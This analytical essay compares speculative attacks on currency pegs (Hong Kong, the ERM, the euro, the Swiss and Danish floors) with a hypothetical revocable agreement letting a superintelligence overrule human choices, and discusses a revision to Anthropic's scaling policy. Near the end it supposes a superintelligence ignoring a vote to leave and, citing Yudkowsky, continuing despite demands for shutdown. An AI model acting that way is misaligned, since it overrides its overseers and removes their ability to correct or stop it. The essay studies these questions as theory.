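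Since 2005 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has promised to sell Hong Kong dollars at 7.75 to the US dollar and to buy them at 7.85. In 2025 banks traded with it at both rates within two months. According to the Exchange Fund Advisory Committee's *Report on Currency Board Operations* (2025), demand for Hong Kong shares and a sharp rise in some Asian currencies pushed the rate to 7.75 in early May. The HKMA sold HK$129.4 billion in four interventions.

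These sales added to the Aggregate Balance, the money that banks hold at the HKMA to settle payments. With so much money available, Hong Kong interest rates fell well below American ones. The HKMA explains that this encouraged carry trades, in which people borrow at a low interest rate in one currency and invest at a higher rate in another. If the difference is 3 percentage points, someone who borrows Hong Kong dollars and buys US dollars at 7.75 earns 3 percent a year, plus up to 1.3 percent if the exchange rate moves to 7.85. She cannot lose on the exchange rate as long as the HKMA keeps its promise at 7.75.

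The carry trades pushed the rate to its limit of 7.85. On 26 June the HKMA bought HK$9.42 billion, its first purchase at that limit since May 2023 (HKMA 2025). By 8 October it had bought HK$119.95 billion in twelve interventions, according to the Exchange Fund Advisory Committee. The Aggregate Balance fell from about HK$174 billion to about HK$54 billion. Hong Kong interest rates rose, the carry trade became less attractive, and the currency had begun to strengthen by mid-August.

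HKMA's *A few observations on the recent developments in the Hong Kong dollar* (2025) calls the currency's move from one limit to the other a testament to the smooth functioning of the system. The system did work as intended, but the episode is weak evidence of resolve to defend the peg. People sold the currency because it was cheap to borrow, not necessarily because they doubted the peg. The interventions also raised interest rates from a very low level, so the defence hurt few borrowers. The attacks of 1997 and 1998 are better evidence, because the government then had to accept high interest rates during a recession.

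### Widening the bands in 1993

The French franc survived the attacks of September 1992 with heavy German support and a joint statement that its central rate was justified. When speculators attacked again in July 1993, ERM members loosened the promise by widening the bands to 15 percent.

The franc's central rate was about 3.35 to the mark, and the old floor was about 3.43. A trader could sell francs at 3.43 to the Bank of France and the Bundesbank, and the franc could then rise by only about 4.5 percent before it reached the other edge of the band. The new floor was about 3.89. Between 3.43 and 3.89 no central bank had to buy, so the franc could fall until buyers thought it cheap. A trader who sold at 3.50 lost about 3 percent if the franc returned to 3.40. Krugman and colleagues write that once a rate floats, worries about future policy are already in the price, and anyone who bets on a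 further fall runs a real risk.

The change hurt the French government less than a devaluation would have, because the central rate stayed the same and France remained in the system. It also depended on France wanting a rate close to the old one, as the franc's later recovery suggests it did. If a country that wanted a rate 20 percent below its old one had widened its band in this way, speculators could have pushed its currency down to the new floor and attacked it there. The looser promise was worth less to exporters and lenders, because two currencies that could previously move by a few percent against each other could now move by about 30 percent.

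### Fear of departure in the euro area

In 1997 Krugman and colleagues thought a country with a fixed exchange rate could be sure of stopping speculation against its currency only by giving that currency up. They expected a group of European countries to lock their exchange rates in 1999, some years before euro notes replaced national ones. They warned that a country could still leave during that interval, so a crisis was possible. No crisis came before the notes appeared in 2002. One came in 2010, when these countries no longer had national currencies for speculators to sell.

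Members adopted the euro at exchange rates that the European treaties describe as irrevocably fixed. The treaties let a country leave the European Union but contain no procedure for leaving only the euro. Investors still considered how a departure might happen. A government that could no longer borrow might be unable to support its banks. If the European Central Bank (ECB) also stopped lending to those banks, the government could keep them open only by issuing its own money. In November 2011 the French and German leaders said a planned Greek referendum would decide whether Greece stayed in the euro, which made exit an openly discussed possibility.

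Without a currency to sell short, people sold government bonds and moved bank deposits to safer countries. Suppose investors think that if Spain left the euro, it would repay its bonds in new money worth 30 percent less. They will ask for about 1.5 percentage points of extra interest if they see a 5 percent chance of departure each year, and 3 points if they see a 10 percent chance. In late July 2012 Spain's ten-year bonds yielded more than 7 percent, about 6 points more than Germany's. Investors also feared an ordinary default, and we cannot tell from the yield alone how much of the difference came from each fear.

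The euro's lack of an exit clause therefore changed the form of the attack. It probably also raised the cost of exit, since a departing government would have had to close its banks while it replaced its money and rewrote contracts. Greece defaulted on much of its debt in March 2012 and stayed in the euro. But a very high cost of exit could not keep Spanish interest rates down once investors thought an exit was possible.

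### The bond purchases that never happened

On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, within its mandate. On 6 September the ECB published the terms of its Outright Monetary Transactions programme. The bank would buy government bonds with up to three years left to run, with no limit set in advance on the amount, but only if the country first accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. No country ever applied and the ECB bought nothing, yet Spain's ten-year yield was only a little above 5 percent by the end of the year.

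A promise can have this effect without being used if lenders mainly fear that other lenders will stop lending. Suppose a government owes as much as its country produces in a year. At an interest rate of 3 percent, it pays 3 percent of national income in interest each year, which it can afford. At 7 percent, it would rather default or leave the euro. Each lender accepts 3 percent if she expects the others to accept it, but wants 7 if she thinks they will refuse to lend. If a central bank is ready to buy the bonds, she no longer has to worry about the others, so she keeps lending and the central bank doesn't need to buy any.

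In 2011, the economist Paul De Grauwe pointed out that Spain paid more to borrow than Britain did, although Britain's public debt was larger relative to its economy. Investors who sell British government bonds receive pounds, and the Bank of England can create more pounds to buy bonds if necessary. Investors who sold Spanish bonds could move the euros to Germany, and Spain had no central bank of its own that could replace them. De Grauwe concluded that membership of the euro exposed governments to self-fulfilling crises that countries with their own currencies could avoid. He and Yuemei Ji later found that, after the ECB's announcement, interest rates fell most in the countries where they had been highest, even though debts were still growing relative to national income.

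Critics accepted that the promise lowered interest rates, but disputed what this proved. Hans-Werner Sinn, a German economist, saw the programme as free insurance for bondholders at taxpayers' expense. Insurance raises the price of a bond whether or not the fear of default was justified. The Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, voted against the programme because he considered it too close to financing governments by printing money. The ECB said the programme targeted only the extra interest caused by unfounded fears of a euro break-up. The Bundesbank told the German Constitutional Court that nobody could reliably separate such fears from well-founded ones, and that a central bank could not guarantee which countries would stay in the euro.

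De Grauwe and Ji's finding is hard to explain if investors looked only at debt ratios, but it does not rebut Sinn's argument, because insurance would also help the riskiest bonds most. Better evidence for De Grauwe is that no government later needed the insurance, though this is not conclusive either. Governments also cut their deficits, and European leaders had agreed in June 2012 to move towards common supervision of banks. From March 2015 the ECB bought large amounts of government bonds under another programme, so nobody can observe what would have happened to Spain or Italy without its support. As in 1992, lenders' fear of one another and the country's weak finances probably both mattered, because lenders had little reason for that fear where finances were strong.

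The ECB's promise was also open to legal challenge. Germany's constitutional court doubted its legality in 2014 and referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in 2015. The German court accepted that ruling, with conditions, in 2016. The prospect of unlimited purchases alone had kept markets calm for almost four years while judges considered whether the ECB could legally make them.

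### The Swiss floor

Switzerland had the opposite problem from Britain or Spain, because investors wanted too many francs. Between 2008 and the summer of 2011 the franc strengthened from 1.6 to almost 1.1 per euro, which hurt Swiss exporters and threatened to push prices down. On 6 September 2011 the Swiss National Bank (SNB) announced that it would no longer tolerate a rate below 1.20 francs per euro and would buy foreign currency in "unlimited quantities". Reuters' *SNB draws line in the sand to weaken franc* (2011) reports that the franc immediately lost about 8 percent of its value.

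A central bank that wants to hold its currency down cannot run out of funds, since it buys foreign currency with money it creates. *Comments on “Reverse Speculative Attacks”* (Martin, 2016) calls this the conventional wisdom. The SNB's promise at first worked much as the ECB's did a year later. According to Business Recorder, the SNB made no purchases in 2013.

Pressure returned at the end of 2014, as the Russian economy weakened and traders came to expect that the ECB would soon create large amounts of euros. On 18 December the SNB announced a charge of 0.25 percent on bank deposits. Its foreign currency holdings rose from 462.7 billion francs in November to 495.1 billion in December. Swissinfo reports that the SNB's chairman, Thomas Jordan, was still telling Swiss television that negative interest rates did not hinder the bank's ability to intervene without limit. On 15 January 2015 he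 announced that the SNB was abandoning the floor immediately. *Abandoning a Currency Peg* (Clement and Polansky, 2016) reports that the franc jumped by as much as 39 percent against the euro before settling about 20 percent higher.

Jordan first explained the decision in a brief statement that day, *The rationale for discontinuing the minimum exchange rate and lowering interest rates* (Jordan, 2015). He called the floor an "exceptional and temporary measure" that had served its purpose. The franc was less overvalued than in 2011, and the euro's fall was now weakening it against the dollar. In an April speech to shareholders, *The Swiss National Bank's monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* (Jordan, 2015), he put much more weight on the SNB's own finances. Keeping the floor would have required ever larger purchases, and the bank's balance sheet might have grown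 to several times Swiss national income. He thought the risks were out of all proportion to the benefits.

Swissinfo's *National Bank head defends currency move* reports the SNB head's estimate that continued purchases would have cost 100 billion francs a month, or about a year's national income in six months. FXStreet (2016), citing the bank's annual report, says the SNB spent 86.1 billion francs on intervention in 2015, most of it in January. Since the floor ended in the middle of that month, 100 billion a month is a plausible estimate of the pace at the time, but it is less certain that this pace would have continued for half a year.

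*Reverse Speculative Attacks* (Amador, Bianchi and colleagues, 2015) models why a central bank might abandon a peg it could maintain. It assumes that the bank prefers to keep the peg but cannot accept a loss above some limit. If the loss were larger, the government would have to put new money into the bank, and parliament might refuse. The bank makes a loss when its own currency rises, because its foreign assets are then worth less in domestic money. The more foreign assets it buys to defend the peg, the more it could lose if the peg ends.

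Suppose that the SNB had held all its reserves in euros and bought another 100 billion francs' worth each month, and that the euro would fall from 1.20 to 1.00 francs once the floor ended.

| Months of further defence | Reserves (billion francs) | Loss when the floor ends (billion francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 83 |
| 1 | 595 | 99 |
| 3 | 795 | 133 |
| 6 | 1,095 | 183 |

If the SNB could bear a loss of at most 100 billion francs, it would have had to abandon the euro floor within about a month. Traders who knew this would have bought francs immediately, forcing the exit even sooner. The 1979 model uses the same backward reasoning, but with a limit on reserves instead of losses. Jordan also believed that waiting would have increased speculation, as Central Banking reported in *Shock end to euro floor avoided ‘enormous’ speculative attack, says SNB’s Jordan*.

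Interest rates offered much less help than they had in Sweden. A central bank can charge 500 percent to people who borrow its currency, but it cannot push interest rates far below zero, because people would then hold banknotes. The SNB set its rate at −0.75 percent as it abandoned the floor. Even at that rate, a trader who earned zero interest on euros would expect to gain by holding francs if she saw more than about a 1-in-26 chance that the franc would jump 20 percent within a year. Amador and colleagues conclude that a peg of this kind is most vulnerable when interest rates are close to their lower limit. They also cite estimates from option prices that imply an average probability of 20 percent that the SNB would abandon the floor, so some traders had doubted the "unlimited" promise all along.

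The model fits the order of events better than the amounts. According to Clement and Polansky, it predicts a rise in reserves twice as large as the actual one. The model's loss limit is also hard to identify in practice. The SNB kept buying foreign currency after 2015, held more than 900 billion francs' worth by 2021, and continued to operate after losing over 130 billion francs in 2022. In 2015, therefore, it was probably closer to the largest loss it was willing to risk than to the largest loss it could survive.

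Jordan's reasoning supports this. He said the floor was "no longer sustainable, and thus justified", but he described a comparison of costs and benefits. The SNB gave up a good deal by abandoning the floor. It cut its 2015 growth forecast from about 2 percent to just under 1 percent, and expected prices to fall by 1.1 percent.

### Denmark's defence

Denmark came under the same pressure within days. Its central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, had kept the krone stable against the German mark since 1982 and against the euro since 1999. After Switzerland abandoned its floor, investors wondered whether the krone would rise next.

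The bank cut its interest rate on deposits four times in less than three weeks, from −0.05 percent to −0.75 percent, according to The Local's *Denmark cuts deposit rate further below zero* (2015). On its advice, the finance ministry stopped issuing government bonds, so foreigners who wanted kroner had fewer safe assets to buy. In January the bank also sold 106.3 billion kroner for foreign currency, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *Interest rate reduction* (2015). It sold another 168.7 billion in February, mostly around the last rate cut on 5 February (Danmarks Nationalbank 2015). It did not need to intervene in the second half of February or in March.

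Danmarks Nationalbank's *The foreign-exchange reserve* (2015) shows that its reserves grew by more than 60 percent in three months, to 737.1 billion kroner. The governor, Lars Rohde, said they had no upper limit. Jordan had claimed the same power a few weeks earlier, and traders had just seen Switzerland abandon its commitment anyway.

The Danish bank faced a similar risk. If the euro had fallen by 10 percent against the krone, reserves of 737 billion kroner would have lost about 74 billion, more than the bank's entire capital of 68 billion. But the bank could only suffer that loss if it let the krone rise. Buying euros therefore exposes a bank to such a loss only if it might one day abandon its peg. The model of the Swiss exit assumes a risk that the currency will eventually rise, because everyone understood that the floor would not last forever. The SNB had called it temporary, whereas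 Danish governments had presented their peg as a permanent part of economic policy for more than thirty years.

Traders also had less to gain in Denmark. They had no obvious reason to expect the krone to jump by 20 percent, and its agreed band within the European system was 2.25 percent on either side. If a trader expected it to rise by 2 percent at most, an interest rate of −0.75 percent made the bet attractive only if she thought the chance of that rise within a year was better than one in three. The same rate was therefore a much stronger deterrent in Denmark than in Switzerland.

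Denmark also had outside support, since the ECB had to intervene too if the krone reached the edge of its band, according to Saxo Bank. By contrast, when Switzerland set its floor, the ECB (2011) only took note of a decision that the SNB had made "under its responsibility". The krone did not reach the edge of its band, so the ECB's obligation was not tested, and sterling's experience suggests some caution about how far the ECB would have gone.

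Much of the Danish pressure came from investors protecting themselves against a rise in the krone rather than seeking a quick profit. Two-thirds of the inflow was domestic, according to IPE's *Danish central bank blames pension funds for pressure on krone*. A pension fund that owns euro assets and owes pensions in kroner loses money if the krone rises, so it can hedge by selling euros for kroner. Once hedged, it has no need to sell more, so this pressure can end sooner than an attack by traders who keep borrowing to enlarge their bets.

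The defence made money for Denmark's central bank, which earned 3.6 billion kroner in 2015, including 2.2 billion from the pressure on the krone (The Local, *Danish central bank says speculators boosted profit*, 2016). It also lowered interest rates, which reduced savers' income but was easier for voters to bear than the higher unemployment and weakened banks that resulted from Sweden's defence in 1992.

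### Which protections change resolve

Most of these protections change either the promiser's resources or its resolve.

| Protection | What it changes | How the promise can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full backing by reserves (Argentina, Hong Kong) | Resources, since the central bank can buy back all the money it has issued | The government chooses to leave, or the banks collapse |
| A peg written into law, and debts in dollars (Argentina) | Resolve, by raising the exit cost | The gap outgrows the exit cost |
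| Wider bands (France) | The gain from an attack | The currency reaches the new floor |
| A shared currency without an exit clause (euro area) | Resolve, by raising the exit cost | The government cannot borrow, or its banks lose central bank support |
| Bond purchases by another institution (the ECB) | Resources, and how much doubt costs the government | The institution withdraws its promise |
| Unlimited creation of the promiser's own money (Switzerland, Denmark) | Resources | The central bank decides that the risk is too great |

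Resources determine whether a promise survives only if a shortage of them would end it. Britain could have borrowed more in 1992 and still left the Exchange Rate Mechanism. Krugman and colleagues argue that British monetary policy was already faultless, so the government would have had to change its preferences to prevent the attack. Similarly, a currency board ensures that nobody can force a government to devalue, but it does not stop the government from choosing to.

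Raising the cost of exit can prevent an unnecessary exit if the gap later closes, as it might in a passing recession, but it makes the eventual exit worse if the gap keeps growing. Argentina's 1991 law helped the country in 1995 and hurt it in 2001, and nobody could have known when it passed which kind of trouble the country would face.

The ECB's programme shows that resources can sometimes substitute for resolve. By lowering interest rates, it reduced how much Spain had to suffer to keep the euro, so the government's existing resolve was enough. This works when doubt about the promise is the main reason it is hard to keep, and when lenders believe that the institution behind it will act. The SNB had no such institution behind it. It could create unlimited francs, but that did not determine how many euros it was willing to own.

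## What this implies for a revocable promise to be overridden by a superintelligence

The Swiss National Bank could have kept its promise but chose to break it. A civilization could do the same with a much larger promise. Suppose it agrees in advance to let a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, overrule some of its later choices. The superintelligence might, for example, stop a government from releasing an engineered virus or a company from building a dangerous rival system. If people keep a way to revoke the agreement, they could do so just when they most need it, because they badly want something the superintelligence forbids.

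Nobody has made a revocable promise to be overridden by a superintelligence, so there are no past attacks on one to study. Models of currency crises can be applied only by analogy, and they are imperfect even for currencies.

### Why anyone would agree to be overruled

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives an early argument for letting an AI overrule people. He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his decision but doesn't give him what he wants. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligence act on humanity's volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agree. If people's future selves would predictably be horrified by a present choice, their extrapolated wishes might override it.

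Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but he would accept box B as soon as someone showed him the diamond was there. Yudkowsky calls this a short distance between a decision and a volition. At a medium distance, people would need long education and argument before they agreed. At a long distance, they would not understand their own extrapolated wish. An override may therefore be most valuable when people find it hardest to accept.

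Yudkowsky describes two ways out, one before the launch and one after. Until the launch, the programmers could switch the system off, or leave that decision to a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also considers letting people review an AI's plans before it carries them out. After the launch, the programmers would have no special role, but the system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it. A crowd demanding a shutdown wouldn't be enough if the superintelligence judged that the same people, better informed, would want it to continue. A revocable agreement differs because living people can end it by their own decision.

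The usual image for such promises is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter by the political theorist Jon Elster, lists several ways people bind themselves, including removing an option, penalizing it, or delaying it. A revocable agreement can use penalties and delays, but removing the option to revoke would make it irrevocable. *Ulysses Unbound*, another chapter of the same book, quotes Spinoza on the ancient Persians, whose kings could not repeal established laws.

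Advanced AI might let a whole civilization bind itself this tightly. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* that it could keep institutions stable for an extremely long time. The research organisation Forethought describes one method in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. An AI would enforce a constitution, and people would store copies of the AI in several places. They could reload the original to check that later versions had kept the same goals, and the arrangement could operate indefinitely.

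Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, says he came to doubt that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. He quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, who said that in politics people try to bind only others. Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth. An agreement to accept overrides would bind people who voted against it and people not yet born. Revoking it would not break their own word, so the embarrassment that Helmut Schmidt counted on to discipline governments might be weak.

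### What an attack would need

In the terms used for currencies, the gap is the difference between what the superintelligence requires and what people would choose for themselves at the time. The exit cost is what they lose by revoking the agreement, including the superintelligence's protection. An attack is an attempt to profit from or prepare for revocation that makes revocation more likely.

An attack on the promise requires somebody who would gain from revocation, such as a government that the superintelligence had stopped from building a weapon, or a faction that expected to write the next agreement. Yudkowsky saw a similar temptation for the people who launch the system. He would let programmers reject an outcome and try again, but he allowed at most three tries. Choosing among three outcomes already gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a single yes-or-no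 choice. Sixteen tries would give them 4 bits. If a civilization can revoke its agreement and start again, whoever controls the restart can keep revoking until the result suits them.

Traders who sell a currency keep their profit, but revoking the promise frees every government, including those that took no risk to bring it about. Each government may therefore prefer to let the others take that risk.

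For an attack to work, states must also have little to lose by betting on revocation, which depends on the penalties. If the superintelligence can prevent disobedience outright, nobody can bet by disobeying. If it only withholds some benefits, a rich state might barely notice. A state could risk even less by preparing for revocation. It could keep its old weapons factories intact, or train people to run the power grid without the superintelligence, and call this prudence. These preparations also reduce what the state would lose by leaving.

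Preparations can also make the agreement more burdensome to keep. If ten states have given up a weapon and each suspects the agreement will end, each has a reason to keep the means to rebuild it. The others then feel less safe, and the superintelligence has to inspect and forbid more. In the exit-cost model, this is a large b, the harm done by an expected exit. For other overrides, b could be close to zero. If the superintelligence stops anyone from releasing a virus, it protects each state whatever the others expect, so a rumour of revocation does little harm.

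Governments can probably coordinate more easily than traders, because there are only about two hundred governments and they can negotiate. They can use those negotiations to agree to stay as well as to leave. A superintelligence might also divide a hostile bloc by offering one member better terms.

People's resolve to keep the promise would also be uncertain. Nobody knows how long they would put up with being overruled, and the founders' patience is poor evidence of their grandchildren's. Under almost any such agreement, resolve would probably be uncertain and some people would probably gain if the agreement were revoked. The other conditions depend heavily on what the superintelligence may overrule and how it enforces its decisions.

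### A bloc that stops complying

Suppose the agreement fails once states with 60 percent of the world's economic output stop complying, because the remaining states then give it up. No state knows this figure exactly, but each has a fairly accurate private estimate. This is a promise with a strength, θ, of 0.6 in the game with many traders. It survives if θ is greater than

θ* = 1 − c

where c is the cost of joining the attack as a fraction of what a participant gains if it succeeds.

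A state that stops complying loses $2 billion of benefits, whether or not the others also stop. If the agreement ends, a state that had stopped complying gains $10 billion, perhaps because it has a head start in an industry that the superintelligence had closed. Then c is 0.2 and θ* is 0.8, so the agreement falls, although it would survive if the states trusted one another to comply. If a state that stops complying loses $6 billion instead, c is 0.6, θ* is 0.4 and the agreement holds.

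These figures are based on the assumption that only participants gain. Suppose instead that every state gains $10 billion when the agreement ends, and participants gain a further $3 billion from a seat at the talks about its replacement. A small state's choice hardly affects whether the agreement ends, so it compares the $2 billion penalty with the extra $3 billion. Now c is about 0.67 and θ* is about 0.33, so the agreement is safe from small states acting separately.

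A large bloc that acts as one can determine whether the agreement holds. If it produces a share s of world output and knows the agreement's strength exactly, the threshold rises to 1 − (1 − s) × c.

| Who might stop complying | Penalty | Gain that only participants receive | Agreements that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small states | $2 billion | $10 billion | weaker than 0.8 |
| Small states | $6 billion | $10 billion | weaker than 0.4 |
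| Small states | $2 billion | $3 billion | weaker than 0.33 |
| Small states and a bloc with 25% of output | $2 billion | $3 billion | weaker than 0.5 |
| Small states and a bloc with 45% of output | $2 billion | $3 billion | weaker than 0.63 |

A bloc with 25 percent of output can't bring down this agreement if everyone decides at the same time, but it might if it stops first, in public, and others follow. A bloc that needs followers, like Obstfeld's large trader, has an obvious reason to sound more confident than it is.

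### The published terms of exit

This example has a single threshold only because states are slightly unsure of the agreement's strength. *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions* suggests drafting a constitution for a superintelligence as a conceptual exercise. If people can revoke such a constitution, its text would presumably explain how. If the text specified that the agreement ends when states with 60 percent of output stop complying, states would no longer be unsure of its strength. More than one outcome would then be possible again, and the agreement could last for decades or fall within a week of a well-publicised speech.

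The founders could avoid much of this trouble by counting votes instead of acts of defiance. In a secret ballot, a state loses nothing if it votes for revocation and the vote fails. A state that prefers to keep the agreement can vote to keep it, however it expects the others to vote. Expectations matter only if they have already made the agreement worse to live under, as in the example of the ten states that suspect one another.

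A waiting period has mixed effects. If a state loses $2 billion a year and revocation takes three years, it pays $6 billion. Where only participants gain, c rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the agreement becomes much safer. But everyone has three years to prepare for the agreement's end, much as traders, once capital controls were gone, could act before ERM ministers met.

### Where trouble would start, and when

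People would resent some overrides more than others. Suppose the superintelligence enforces three bans, with a and b both 1, and people can revoke each ban separately at an exit cost of 0.01. The gaps are invented and use the same scale as the currency examples.

| What the superintelligence forbids | Gap | Cost of keeping the ban if people trust it to last | Cost if they expect revocation | Result |
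|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing engineered viruses | 3% | 0.0009 | 0.0036 | stays |
| Building new weapons | 7% | 0.0049 | 0.0196 | depends on expectations |
| Altering children's genes | 12% | 0.0144 | 0.0576 | ends |

Now suppose people can only revoke the three bans together, at an exit cost of 0.03. If they trust the agreement, the bans cost 0.0202 in total, which is less than the exit cost, so people keep all three, even the one they would have revoked on its own. If they expect revocation, the total rises to 0.0808 and they revoke all three. Joining the bans therefore saves the most unpopular one when people trust the agreement, but it also lets an attack end the ban on viruses, which no attack could have ended on its own.

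Early tests are likely if people doubt one another's resolve and the gap is growing. In Krugman's model of two governments that look alike, a good reputation delays the first attack. A new agreement has no reputation yet, so its first test might come while the gap is still small. But the gap could shrink if people discover that earlier overrides were right, as when Fred finds the diamond in box B, and then a test may never come.

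People learn different things from a test depending on who bears the hardship of the defence. If a bloc refuses to comply and the superintelligence prevents it from acting, everyone learns how powerful the superintelligence is, but little about how long people will tolerate it. If ordinary people have to endure a year of shortages to keep the agreement, they show more resolve, but they may also use some of it up, as Sweden's government did in September 1992.

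### How the comparison breaks down

A currency trader can bet against a government without having any quarrel with it. No market exists for shorting this promise, so attacks would have to come mainly from people with a direct interest in ending it, and would probably be rarer and slower as a result. Traders could still bet on revocation indirectly by buying shares in a company whose product the superintelligence has banned, since the company would be worth more after revocation. If there were a large betting market on revocation, someone could also place a bet there and then try to bring revocation about.

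Without a market, there would also be no interest rate through which traders' doubts could affect homeowners within a day. People would lose a possible warning, although interest rates gave little warning in 1992.

Another difference is that the enforcer may know people better than they know themselves. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that might work from a complete readout of a person's brain. If it could foresee that people would revoke an agreement, it could relax the rules before anyone attacked. He expected his own design to do something similar, with a predictable future outcry changing the rules now. Observers would then see few attacks, because the superintelligence would already have relaxed the rules.

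Inside a crisis zone, the outcome depends on what people expect, so even a superintelligence that predicts well has no settled fact about their resolve to discover. If it publishes a forecast, the forecast itself can strengthen or weaken their resolve. Yudkowsky uses the term "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, and he wanted the system to leave options open in those cases.

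The superintelligence that enforces the agreement might also be able to stop people from leaving it. The Bank of England could not stop the British government from leaving the ERM, but a superintelligence that runs the power grid and the communications network might be able to ignore a vote to leave. As with an irrevocable peg, nobody would then have a reason to attack, but people would be stuck with the agreement however large the gap became. If they can't tell whether they could leave, they depend on the superintelligence's promise to obey them, and they can test that promise only by trying to leave.

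Finally, traders in 1992 had years of realignments to learn from, whereas the first generation to live under an override could only guess how one another would behave. Small agreements could provide some experience, such as one giving an AI a veto over one kind of experiment for five years. But people's compliance with a mild ban would be little evidence that they would comply with a painful one.

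### A pledge dropped without an attack

A promiser can also give up a commitment that nobody is attacking. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, first published its safety policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote its earlier pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The pledge implied that the company would pause if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge.

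Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate was hostile to regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND that describes the highest security standard as "currently not possible".

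The company dropped some of its commitments to wait, but it still promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It would also delay if all its competitors at that level could make such an argument and its own measures were weaker than theirs. The old pledge was conditional too. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that, from the second version on, let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

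The exit-cost model partly fits this case. Keeping the pledge was going to get harder as models improved, and the pledge carried an exit cost, because breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Williams and Freund report that some people did lose trust in the company's commitments. But little of the case resembles a speculative attack. A competitor gains if Anthropic pauses, so it has no reason to push the company into dropping the pledge. Neither Anthropic nor Williams and Freund suggest that doubts about the pledge made it harder to keep. By its own account, Anthropic changed the policy because of what it expected other developers to do. That account comes from an interested party, although Williams and Freund largely accept it.

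Expectations about other promisers can therefore matter even when nobody is betting that a promise will be abandoned. If every developer paused, none would fall behind, so each could easily keep its pledge. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now weaken their pledges. States that had each agreed to obey a superintelligence would face the same problem. One state might drop out because it expected its rivals to, even if it did not want the agreement to fail.

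Williams and Freund also point out that under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A civilization could weaken its agreement in the same way, without ever voting to revoke it, by deciding that one unwelcome override after another lay outside the superintelligence's authority.

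Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a simple, public procedure for changes. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting a separate trust. The July version lists four further revisions since February. Easy revision can also strengthen a promise. According to Anthropic's own log (2026), revision 3.2, in April, gave the trust a say over who reviews the company's risk reports.

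### The case for keeping the exit

The option to revoke an agreement can be a weakness, but it is also the remedy if the agreement turns out to be a mistake. Britain cut its interest rates and recovered after it left the ERM, whereas Argentina had made leaving its dollar peg so costly that it kept the peg too long. A mistaken agreement with a superintelligence could do far more damage than a bad exchange rate and might never end.

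Yudkowsky took the risk of a mistake seriously. He criticised people who would program an AI with a few moral principles and no escape clause, and he thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights he would get at least three wrong. But he also saw a danger in letting people today veto the future. Much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, including changes that most people now regard as progress. He was certain that something about a good future would horrify people today.

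People therefore can't decide whether to revoke on the basis of horror alone. They feel a large gap when an override is wrong, and they may feel an equally large one when it is right but hard to understand. A government considering devaluation at least knows whether it wants a cheaper currency. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Ulysses gave his orders before he heard the song, and a civilization can likewise decide in advance what counts as a considered wish to leave. It could require two votes some years apart, for example, though the agreement could do serious harm between them.

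Explanations would help people judge an override, since Fred stops objecting once he sees the diamond. Yudkowsky wanted any lasting rules to be understandable, but he guessed that the superintelligence would hurt people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. This is awkward for a revocable agreement, because people who can revoke it but get no explanation would have to judge an override mainly by how much they dislike it.

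An unreliable exit can itself cause a rush to leave. Suppose another year under the agreement brings a benefit of 1, and the agreement has a one in ten chance of being a serious mistake. If it is a mistake and the exit has closed by the time people find out, they lose 50. If they think there is a 30 percent chance that the exit will close during the year, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × 0.3 × 50, or 1.5. This is more than the benefit of waiting, so they do better by revoking now, even though the agreement is probably sound. If they put the chance of closure at 10 percent, the expected loss is only 0.5, and they do better by staying.
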